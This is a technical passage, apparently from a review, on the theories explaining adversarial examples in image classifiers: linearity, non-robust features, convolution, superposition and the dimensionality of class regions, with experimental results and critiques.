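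A different objection concerns deep networks directly. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of these regions, and that they are packed more densely in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but the finding rules out only the literal assumption that a network is linear around each image. The slope can still be similar from one region to the next, which is all the attack needs. It is less clear how far the attack can rely on the slope, since the one-step ImageNet attacks that Akhtar and Mian describe gained little from larger changes to the image.

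### Random convolutional networks

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel prove that in one class of networks the slope stays steady over a long enough distance to change the label. Their network has a fixed number of convolutional layers and a single output, whose sign is the label. They draw its weights at random from the distribution commonly used to set weights before training. For any given image with values between −1 and 1, there is at least a 95% chance that one gradient step flips the sign, and the length of that step does not grow with image size.

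An image x with d values, most of them well away from zero, has an L2 norm of order √d, so a step of constant length is of order ‖x‖/√d. For a 224 × 224 × 3 image, 1/√d is 1/388, so the step is about 0.26% of the image's norm, ignoring the constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. No general result could guarantee a much smaller step, because even a linear classifier with random weights w typically requires one of this size. Its weights are nearly perpendicular to x, so its score is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d in magnitude, and bringing that score to zero takes a step of about ‖x‖/√d.

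The proof rests on three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output is small. Its size is at most some constant a.
2. The gradient is large. Its length at the original image is at least some constant C.
3. The gradient changes slowly. Anywhere within a distance 2a/C of the image, it differs from the original gradient by at most C/3.

Together they guarantee that the output changes sign. Suppose a is 1, the output is positive and the gradient has length C = 0.5. A step against the gradient may then have length 2a/C = 4. The output falls at a rate of at least 0.5 − 0.5/3 = 1/3 along the whole step, so it falls by at least 4/3. Since it started at no more than 1, it ends at −1/3 or below.

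The output is small because the last layer sums many terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. The contributions from a step along the gradient have the same sign, so they add up. This is the same contrast between noise and an aligned perturbation, but in a network with several layers.

Convolution makes the third lemma harder to prove. To limit how fast the gradient changes, Daniely and Mehalel need to limit how much any layer can stretch its input. A convolutional layer written as a matrix is very large, and its entries are far from independent because the layer uses the same weights at every position. Daniely and Mehalel therefore use a Fourier decomposition, which splits the input into wave patterns of different frequencies. Because the layer treats all positions alike, it turns a pattern of one frequency into another pattern of the same frequency. The matrix therefore separates into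 one small block per frequency, with at most twice as many dimensions as the input has channels (a colour image has three). Standard results on random matrices limit the stretch of each block, and the chances of failure, added over all frequencies, total less than 1%.

The assumptions exclude most networks in use. The depth has to stay constant as the network grows, and the number of channels can't increase much from one layer to the next, whereas many image networks jump from 3 to 64 in the first layer. Every layer, including the input, also needs a number of channels at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. The constants in the proof aren't optimized, and one lemma sets the factor in this condition at 400 million. The activation has to be smooth, which rules out ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for ReLU too. *Existence of Adversarial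 Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) had already covered ReLU without restricting growth in width, but its theorem gives no method of finding the perturbation and allows a larger one.

The most serious limit is that the weights are random. An untrained network has learned nothing, so its label for a photograph is neither right nor wrong. Training is meant to widen the gaps between scores, so the first lemma might not hold for a trained network. Training also changes the gradients. Even so, DeepFool's measurements on trained networks are close to 1/√d. Its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's norm on GoogLeNet, where 1/√d is 0.26%, and 2.3% on a CIFAR-10 network, where it is 1.8%. But these are only two networks, and because the constants are unknown, the match could be a coincidence. Daniely also cites proofs by Vardi and by Melamed,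 each with colleagues, that adversarial examples exist in trained networks of depth two.

Training can also reduce fragility without changing the number of inputs. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues withstands PGD far better than ordinary networks with the same inputs. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small fully connected network without perturbed images. They trained it one layer at a time, with each layer learning to keep images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Its accuracy under FGSM fell more slowly than that of a network trained in the usual way. The main comparison tested only FGSM and random noise, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, a large number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation if the training method makes this much difference.

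### Directions that images share

If the direction of a perturbation matters more than its starting point, one perturbation should work on many images. Goodfellow and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2014, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later found strong support for it with their universal perturbations. The effect is easy to explain for a linear classifier with two classes, because the boundary is flat and the shortest way across it has the same direction from every image on one side.

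To test how far this holds for a deep network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation for each of many validation images on CaffeNet. Each perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so it shows which way the boundary faces near that image. They scaled the perturbations to equal length, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which show how many directions account for most of the columns. The values fell much faster than those of a matrix of random vectors, so most of the boundary directions lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input.

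They then tested whether random perturbations from this subspace would fool CaffeNet. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000, chosen at random from the span of the 100 leading directions, changed nearly 38% of the network's labels on images that had not been used to find those directions. Entirely random noise of that size changed 10%, while the universal perturbation, whose direction the algorithm selects for its effect, changed about 85%. If the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise, which needs a norm of around 20,000 to fool the network on most images.

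This supports a loose version of the linear account. Shuffling the sample produces universal perturbations that are nearly perpendicular to one another, whereas under a strict version they would all share a single direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues claim only that the shared subspace is part of the cause. Their measurements do not explain why training produces boundaries that face the same few directions, and the networks they studied date from 2016 or earlier.

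### Whether such examples are inevitable

Some theorists have argued that any classifier must have adversarial examples, whatever its architecture or training. Their argument uses concentration of measure, the tendency for nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape to lie close to any surface that cuts it in half. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, 99% of the points in either hemisphere lie within about 0.007 of the equator.

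An isoperimetric inequality extends this to regions of any shape. In the version that Daniely proves, if a region covers a share μ of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the share of the sphere within a distance r of that region is at least

1 − exp(−(d − 2) r² μ² / 8).

On a sphere in 150,528 dimensions, 99% of all points are within 0.031 of a region that covers half the sphere, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. So if a classifier gives one label to half of the sphere and another to the rest, almost every point is close to a point with the other label. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it would apply equally to a person sorting the same points.

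The conclusion depends on how the images are distributed. Daniely writes that Fawzi and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube, and that each label covers a non-negligible share of them. Shafahi and colleagues extend the result to images that particular generative models produce.

Photographs are not spread evenly over the space of possible images, almost all of which look like static. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of a single ImageNet concept have only about 20 effective dimensions out of 150,528. For CIFAR-10 classes, the estimate is 10 or 20 out of 3,072, depending on the method. If images were spread evenly over a sphere in 20 dimensions, the inequality would need a distance of 2.9 to guarantee the same 99%. That distance is more than the sphere's diameter, so the guarantee would be trivial.

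That means the proof of inevitability doesn't apply to natural images, but it gives a network little protection, because the attacker's altered image doesn't have to be natural. The attacker can change any of the 150,528 values, including in combinations that hardly vary among photographs, and the training images do little to determine where the boundary lies in those directions.

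## The view that networks rely on patterns people do not see

The training images may determine the boundary in those directions more than the geometry suggests. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain patterns that predict the label, though people cannot see them and a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Training only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over other patterns that work equally well. The network learns both, so an attacker can change its answer by altering only the patterns that people miss.

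On this view, the network relies on patterns that are real evidence of the class, and the attacker fakes those patterns. Tanay and Griffin's tilted classifier differs because it gives weight to a pixel that carries no information about the class.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

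E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images and their labels. It is γ-robustly useful if it still points to the right class after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore make the feature indicate the wrong class on average.

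The simplest features measure how far an image lies along one direction in pixel space. If images vary along that direction with a standard deviation of σ, scaling the feature to variance 1 means dividing by σ. A perturbation with an L2 norm of ε can then shift the feature by up to ε/σ, so the worst perturbation lowers the average from ρ to ρ − ε/σ. Suppose ε is 0.5 and two features both have a ρ of 0.6, so ordinary training does not distinguish between them. If the first has a σ of 5, the worst perturbation lowers its average by only 0.1, to 0.5. If the second has a σ of 0.1, its average falls by 5, to −4.4.

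Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for two classes with Gaussian distributions, the vulnerability comes entirely from a mismatch between how the attacker's budget and the best classifier measure distance. The budget counts a step equally in every direction, while the classifier is more sensitive in directions where the data vary little. For a given total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. Robust training learns the same class averages but treats the data as if they varied more in the low-variance directions, which makes the classifier less sensitive to those directions.

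### The relabelling experiment

Whether photographs contain useful, non-robust features is a question for experiment. The main test by Ilyas and colleagues went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t. Use PGD to perturb the image towards t, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is about 2.3 levels out of 255 for each value.
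3. Label the perturbed image t.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels alone.
5. Test it on ordinary, unperturbed images with their correct labels.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the class t at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so they labelled every bird "cat" and every cat "deer". A person who learned from this second training set would call birds cats and get nearly all the ordinary test images wrong.

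| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet, for which the perturbation budget was 3, groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine, such as "bird" and "fish". Its figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 classes are kinds of dog.

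In the next-class version, every training image is labelled as something other than what it visibly shows, so the new network can only have learned to recognise cats from the perturbations that the researchers added to pictures of birds. What it learned also worked on unperturbed photographs, so ordinary pictures of cats must contain some of the same patterns. If the perturbations had exploited only accidental weaknesses of the original network, the new one would have learned to look for something that ordinary pictures of cats lack and would have done no better than chance.

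This view could also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that imitates those patterns for one network also does so for others. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to similar weights, and shared patterns in the data could explain why the weights are similar. To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that became more accurate on ordinary images after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations when they were trained normally instead. The theory predicts this result, but five architectures are few, and some may resemble a ResNet-50 in other ways that raise both their accuracy and how often they are fooled.

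### Taking the patterns out of the training set

If non-robust features cause the fragility, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried this using a robust network, which they had trained adversarially. For each training image, they altered another randomly chosen image until it produced the same response in the robust network's last hidden layer, then gave it the training image's label. The altered image should then contain the features the robust network uses, while anything else in it has no connection with the label.

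A network trained in the ordinary way on these images classified 85.40% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy was 48.20% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, and 21.85% with a budget of 0.5. A network trained in the ordinary way on the original images scored 4.49% and 0% under the same attacks. Training on a control set built in the same way from a non-robust network gave 0.82% and 0%, so the procedure alone doesn't produce the robustness. The attacks included PGD with up to 2,500 steps but predate AutoAttack.

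The training data therefore matter, though adversarial training still did far better, with 82.48% and 70.90%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap when they replicated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, accuracy was 61.6% for their adversarially trained network and 2.0% for the one trained on "robust" images. When they used this second network to build another set of images, the images looked like those from a non-robust network. The second network had apparently relied on non-robust features, even though its training images came from a robust network.

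One possible reason is that the two sorts of feature are hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the phrase "patterns people do not see" is partly inaccurate, since a person might see the whiskers clearly but miss a slight change to them.

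### Objections and replies

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several critical comments on the work, along with the original team's replies in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a problem with the random-label version. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the perturbation then adds a little back, and the new network could learn from that. Engstrom and colleagues accept that this can happen and say they designed the next-class version partly to rule it out. In that version, the robust feature starts out strongly correlated with the wrong label, and a shift of 0.1 can't reverse the correlation. The next-class version's 43.7% is therefore better evidence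 than the random-label version's 63.3%, although it is lower.

The definition has a weakness too. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh constructs a feature by adding a useful, robust feature to a useless, fragile one. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues concede this flaw in the definition but argue that their experiment rules out such features as the explanation. By their reasoning, a perturbation would reverse only the fragile part, so the new network would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong class.

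In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that the relabelling effect doesn't require perturbed inputs. He trained a model on unmodified images with entirely wrong labels, and it still did better than chance on the original test set. He concluded that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues agree that one network passes its features on to the next, and say that this is their own hypothesis. For example, a moderately accurate model might connect green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new model trained on that mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which is often right. But people can easily see green grass, so above-chance accuracy after relabelling doesn't by itself prove that the useful patterns are invisible. The evidence for that has to come from the small perturbation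 budget.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) instead attribute the result to interference between useful features that share the same units inside the network.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations for which the relabelling experiment fails. He attacked a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each step pushed the image towards the wrong class for that network and towards the correct class for ten others trained from different starting weights. The resulting perturbations, limited to 8/255, fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Perturbations made with ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) fooled the target 99.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time.

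He then relabelled the images with the next class and trained new networks on them. The network trained with his perturbations classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly. It gave the next class in the list for 75.9% of them, because it had learned the visible content instead of the perturbations. The network trained with ordinary PGD perturbations classified 23.7% correctly and gave the next class for 40.4%.

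Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained on their next-class images relied more on the hidden patterns than on the visible ones. In Nakkiran's PGD tests, networks relied more on the visible patterns under L-infinity, but slightly more on the hidden ones under L2, at 33.2% against 27.3%. Networks can thus learn from non-robust features, but whether they rely more on these than on visible patterns depends on the set-up.

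Nakkiran also showed that networks can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. He generated images that were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, including those with wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Training for a single pass through the data produced a robust network. This result is close to Tanay and Griffin's account, in which fragility comes from fitting awkward training images.

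Engstrom and colleagues replied that they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do or that the dataset is the only cause. They argue that repairing a network's accidental faults will therefore not be enough. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks and that networks learn nothing useful from them, which fits their explanation of transfer.

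In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each sort is. They first repeated the relabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with next-class labels. The basic result holds, though the second figure is ten points lower than in 2019. When they built the perturbations using Nakkiran's method, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

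They compared how four other networks, trained identically from different starting weights, responded to an image before and after the perturbation. If the response hardly changed, they took the perturbation to exploit a fault of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. If a bug is any case where the change was less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, bugs made up 39.6% of the successful PGD examples on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation limit of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Most research uses the 8/255 limit, at which nearly all of the examples that PGD finds also affect other networks.

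The measure assumes that a perturbation which affects other networks does so through patterns in the data, so it can't independently confirm that explanation of transfer. But further results suggest that Crawford and colleagues are distinguishing perturbations that really differ. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples built not to transfer kept theirs 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

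The other result concerns sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. Yet the average change per pixel needed to alter the features that networks share stayed at 0.013, against 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. This is fairly good evidence that there are two separate weaknesses, since the method reduced one without changing the other.

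Some researchers doubt how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. That is a stricter test than accuracy on the same ten classes, which is all Ilyas and colleagues need to explain why a classifier picks up non-robust features.

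### What convolution contributes

Nothing in the account so far depends on convolution. Convolution may matter more for universal perturbations, which seem to carry less information about the classes. Park and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment on ten groups of ImageNet classes. The new network reached 74.5% accuracy when trained with image-specific perturbations, 34.3% when each perturbation had to work on 16 images, and 23.2% with universal perturbations. Universal perturbations also give a new network fewer distinct examples to learn from, which may explain part of the drop. Still, if they contain so little of what distinguishes the classes, something else must help them fool networks so widely.

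*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) suggests that the architecture makes networks sensitive to wave patterns. A convolutional layer turns a wave pattern of one frequency into another of the same frequency, a property that Daniely and Mehalel later used in their proof. In a stack of such layers without non-linear steps, and with image edges that wrap around, the input that the network amplifies most is therefore a single wave, which looks like regular stripes. Layers that shrink the image mix a few frequencies together. Real networks are non-linear, so the argument gives a reason to expect them to be sensitive to waves but does not prove that they are.

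They tested it by adding one wave to every image. The attacker chooses only two numbers, the wave's horizontal and vertical frequency, and can find good values by trying them and checking the labels. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by at most 10/255 of its range, the best wave for each of four convolutional designs changed 50.7% to 82.3% of labels. Random noise within the same limit changed at most 8.1%. On ImageNet, under the same limit, a single wave used against four architectures changed 34.6% to 49.7% of labels, compared with 45.5% to 64.8% for the best universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published. Changing one pixel by its full range had almost no effect on any network.

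Tsuzuku and Sato ran the same test on a fully connected network with two hidden layers to see whether convolution was responsible. This network was more resistant to waves than the convolutional networks, and on most datasets it had no especially sensitive frequencies. This is the most direct evidence that convolution plays a part, but they tested only one small fully connected design, and the convolutional networks were also much deeper, so convolution was not the only difference.

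Convolution isn't enough to make a network sensitive to waves either. At a limit of 30/255, waves changed only 0.1% of the VGG design's labels on MNIST digits and none on a set of house numbers, but at a limit of 10/255 they changed 95.8% on CIFAR-100. Since the design was the same, the training data must strongly affect this sensitivity.

On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato found convolutional networks most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and relatively resistant to high ones, although adversarial perturbations are popularly thought to consist of high frequencies, the fine detail that people barely notice. FGSM perturbations were also concentrated at the frequencies to which each network was sensitive, and these varied with the dataset and the network's design. Engstrom and colleagues describe work by Hendrycks and Gilmer in which models learned to classify images from their high-frequency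 part alone, so fine detail does contain useful information, whatever the architecture.

A preference for texture over shape also seems to come at least partly from the training images. Ilyas and colleagues cite work in which Geirhos and colleagues removed texture information from a version of ImageNet, left the convolution unchanged, and found that resistance to certain corruptions improved. Corruption is a much weaker test than an attack, so this does not establish that adversarial perturbations exploit texture.

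Convolution helps a network recognise an object wherever it appears, but this shift invariance can also make the network less robust. In one simple example, the images are greyscale, 224 pixels square, and zero everywhere except for one dot. The dot is always in the same place and has the value 1 in one class and −1 in the other. A linear classifier can use that pixel alone, and an attacker must then change it by 1 to reach the boundary. But a linear classifier that gives the same answer however the image shifts has to weight all 50,176 pixels equally. It still labels every image correctly, yet an attacker can reach its boundary by changing each pixel by 1/50,176, a perturbation with an L2 norm of only 1/224.

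Training data can have the same effect without any convolution. If the dots can appear anywhere, equal weights are also the best choice for an unrestricted linear classifier, which becomes just as fragile. A non-linear classifier could avoid this fragility in both cases by finding the most extreme pixel and using its sign, which would put the boundary about 0.7 away. Whether a trained convolutional network finds such a solution depends on how it learns as well as on its architecture.

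## The view that features overlap and class regions are too large

In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis argued that networks misread perturbed images because the features inside them overlap. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues argued that networks make these errors because they confidently assign too many images to each class, including vast numbers that look like static to a person. Most doubts about both accounts arise because they rely on quantities that are hard to measure in a real network.

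### Features that share dimensions

A layer with n units turns each image into n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that the layer's output is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. At most n directions can all be at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most images, a network can represent far more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that as superposition formed in small artificial networks, they became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples.

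The price of superposition is interference. Write fᵢ for the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ for its activation. As Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, set out, reading feature j from the layer gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

False activation is the sum of the contributions from the other features. On ordinary images few features are active, so this sum stays small, and the network can learn a negative bias that cancels it. An attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the sign of each change so that the contributions add up.

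Suppose a layer has 100 features of equal length in 20 dimensions. Their typical overlap is at least 0.2. If the attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, choosing the signs to raise the target feature, each change adds only 0.01 to the target, but together they add 0.99, almost as much as if the target were fully present. With random signs, the total would be about 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same kind of sum over pixels instead of features. Gorton and Lewis add that the false activations pass to the next layer, where the attacker can exploit interference again.

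### Toy models, in both directions

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

They measured an attack by how much it increased the reconstruction error, because the model isn't a classifier. They controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero. When features seldom occur together, overlap does little harm and the model represents more of them. Each represented feature has a direction of length about 1, so dividing the sum of the squared weights by 20, the number of dimensions, gives the number of features per dimension.

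Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, varying the probability that a feature was active from 100% down to 10%, and attacked each with a gradient step of up to 10% of the average input's norm. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs, each pair sharing one dimension. Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. They argue that this should have weakened the trend, because an attack has fewer active outputs to exploit when features are sparse.

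Gorton and Lewis then changed robustness and measured superposition. Models trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs had fewer features per dimension than ordinary models of the same sparsity. In the pair they examined most closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference on average. But the robust models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition cannot be the only factor. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters too.

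Stevinson and colleagues used a toy task closer to classification. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network has to compress this evidence through a narrow layer, then pick the class with the most. The researchers can work out the correct answer for any perturbed input, so they know when the network is wrong. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD) pointed close to the direction their theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

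That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network is linear and the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. A good attack would follow that gradient with or without superposition. Overlap changes which inputs have a nonzero gradient. Without overlap, the attack could alter only the evidence for those two classes, and reversing the network's answer would generally also reverse the correct answer. The results on transfer are more informative. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the feature arrangements of separately trained models became more alike.

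Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The softmax regression that Szegedy and colleagues fooled in 2013 supports the claim that it is not necessary, because that model needs only ten class directions for digit images with 784 pixels, so the directions don't have to overlap.

### The test on ResNet18

Some overlap in real networks is unavoidable. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. But nobody has a list of the features such a network uses, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. More superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild, because there are more features to capture and they interfere more.

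Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary ResNet18 with versions that other researchers had trained adversarially, using L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoder rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, whether it could use 8, 16 or 32 entries at a time. They take this as a sign that robust training reduces superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could change superposition in the toy model by varying sparsity, but they had no way to change it directly in a real network. They could only vary the robust training and measure the autoencoder's error, so the experiment can't show that removing superposition would make a ResNet18 robust. Even the effect of robust training on superposition is uncertain, because the error is only a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of nothing else that would lower the error, but robust training might also make activations vary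 in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

They also counted how many dictionary entries each image activated. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 entries on average and images perturbed with PGD activated 351, as one would expect if the attack works by activating many features at once. Images perturbed with FGSM activated only 128. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to PGD being the stronger attack.

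A different proxy gives a less tidy answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but measured each dictionary entry's share pᵢ of the total activation and computed

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

which they call the number of effective features. Four entries with equal shares count as 4, while one entry with 97% and three with 1% each count as about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives their measure of superposition.

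Adversarial training can raise or lower this number, which suggests that robustness does not always require less superposition. In small networks, it raised the number to up to twice its starting value when there were two classes to tell apart, but lowered it by up to 60% when there were ten. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the late layers ended up with as many as four times more. The increase in the late layers disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while those without it have to drop some.

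On that reading, Gorton and Lewis's result could still hold for the thousand classes of ImageNet. But if superposition is the main cause, it is hard to explain why a network would become more robust while packing in more features. The feature count also changes with the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks analysed in the same way.

### The region that belongs to a class

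Salvatore and colleagues leave the inside of the network aside and look at the images it accepts. For a class c, they define its "perceptual manifold" as the set of all possible images x, natural or not, for which

p(c | x) > 0.9,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the class. To sample this region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of c, keeping every pixel within its legal range, until the probability passes 90%.

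They then ask in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

Variances of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give 9/3 = 3 dimensions. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. The table compares participation ratios for three networks without robust training.

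| Network | Numbers per image | Class region of the network | Natural images of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives at least 500 dimensions for the WideResNet's regions, still far more than for natural images. CLIP matches images with written descriptions, so each of its regions contains the images that match one description closely enough. The region for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

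Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that if the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must be close to that region.

They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of differing robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust, and those regions were farther from random starting images. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the "deer", "dog" and "horse" regions had only 80 to 140 dimensions, and some samples from them looked like the animals. A similar correlation appeared among robust ImageNet networks.

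The relationship between robustness and the dimension of class regions is loose in places. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had a "frog" region with 3,016 dimensions, nearly as many as an undefended network's. The evidence from the 18 networks is also only correlational, because none had been trained specifically to have smaller class regions. Adversarial training, the dominant defence, could produce both robustness and lower-dimensional regions without one causing the other.

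### How distance depends on dimension

Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified model in which the class region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point in a D-dimensional cube. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so two random images of CIFAR-10 size are at a squared distance of about 3,072/6 = 512. The first term is the part of this gap in directions where the ellipsoid has no width. The second is what remains in the other directions once the ellipsoid's own radius has covered some of the gap.

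With radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, R is about 19.3, and a typical random image is at a squared distance of about 509 from a 20-dimensional ellipsoid. With all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, although Salvatore and colleagues state a value of about 50. The usual perturbation budget of 8/255 allows a squared L2 norm of at most about 3, which is too small to move a typical random image into the ellipsoid by either figure.

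The formula also shows that a high dimension alone does not bring the region close. A ball of radius 1 that extends in all 3,072 dimensions would be at a squared distance of about 468. The participation ratio is the same for this ball and a much larger one, because multiplying every variance by the same number does not change it.

Robustness depends on how far the images people care about are from the regions of other classes, so a large region does not by itself make a network fragile. Suppose a classifier labels an image "white" if its average pixel is lighter than mid-grey and "black" otherwise. Each class fills half of image space and extends in every dimension, but an attacker must raise the average pixel of an all-black image by half the full range to change its label.

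### How the samples affect the measurement

The sampling method may also partly explain the high figures. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, and a million samples of it, the number Salvatore and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. An undefended network becomes confident after a very small change to the noise, so its samples are still nearly pure noise and would give a figure close to 3,060 almost regardless of the region's shape. A robust network needs a larger change, so its samples differ more from pure noise. Part of the correlation across the 18 networks may therefore reflect only that robust networks are harder to push into a chosen class.

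Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements starting from natural images, and the results agreed closely with those from noise. This check did not cover the dimensions.

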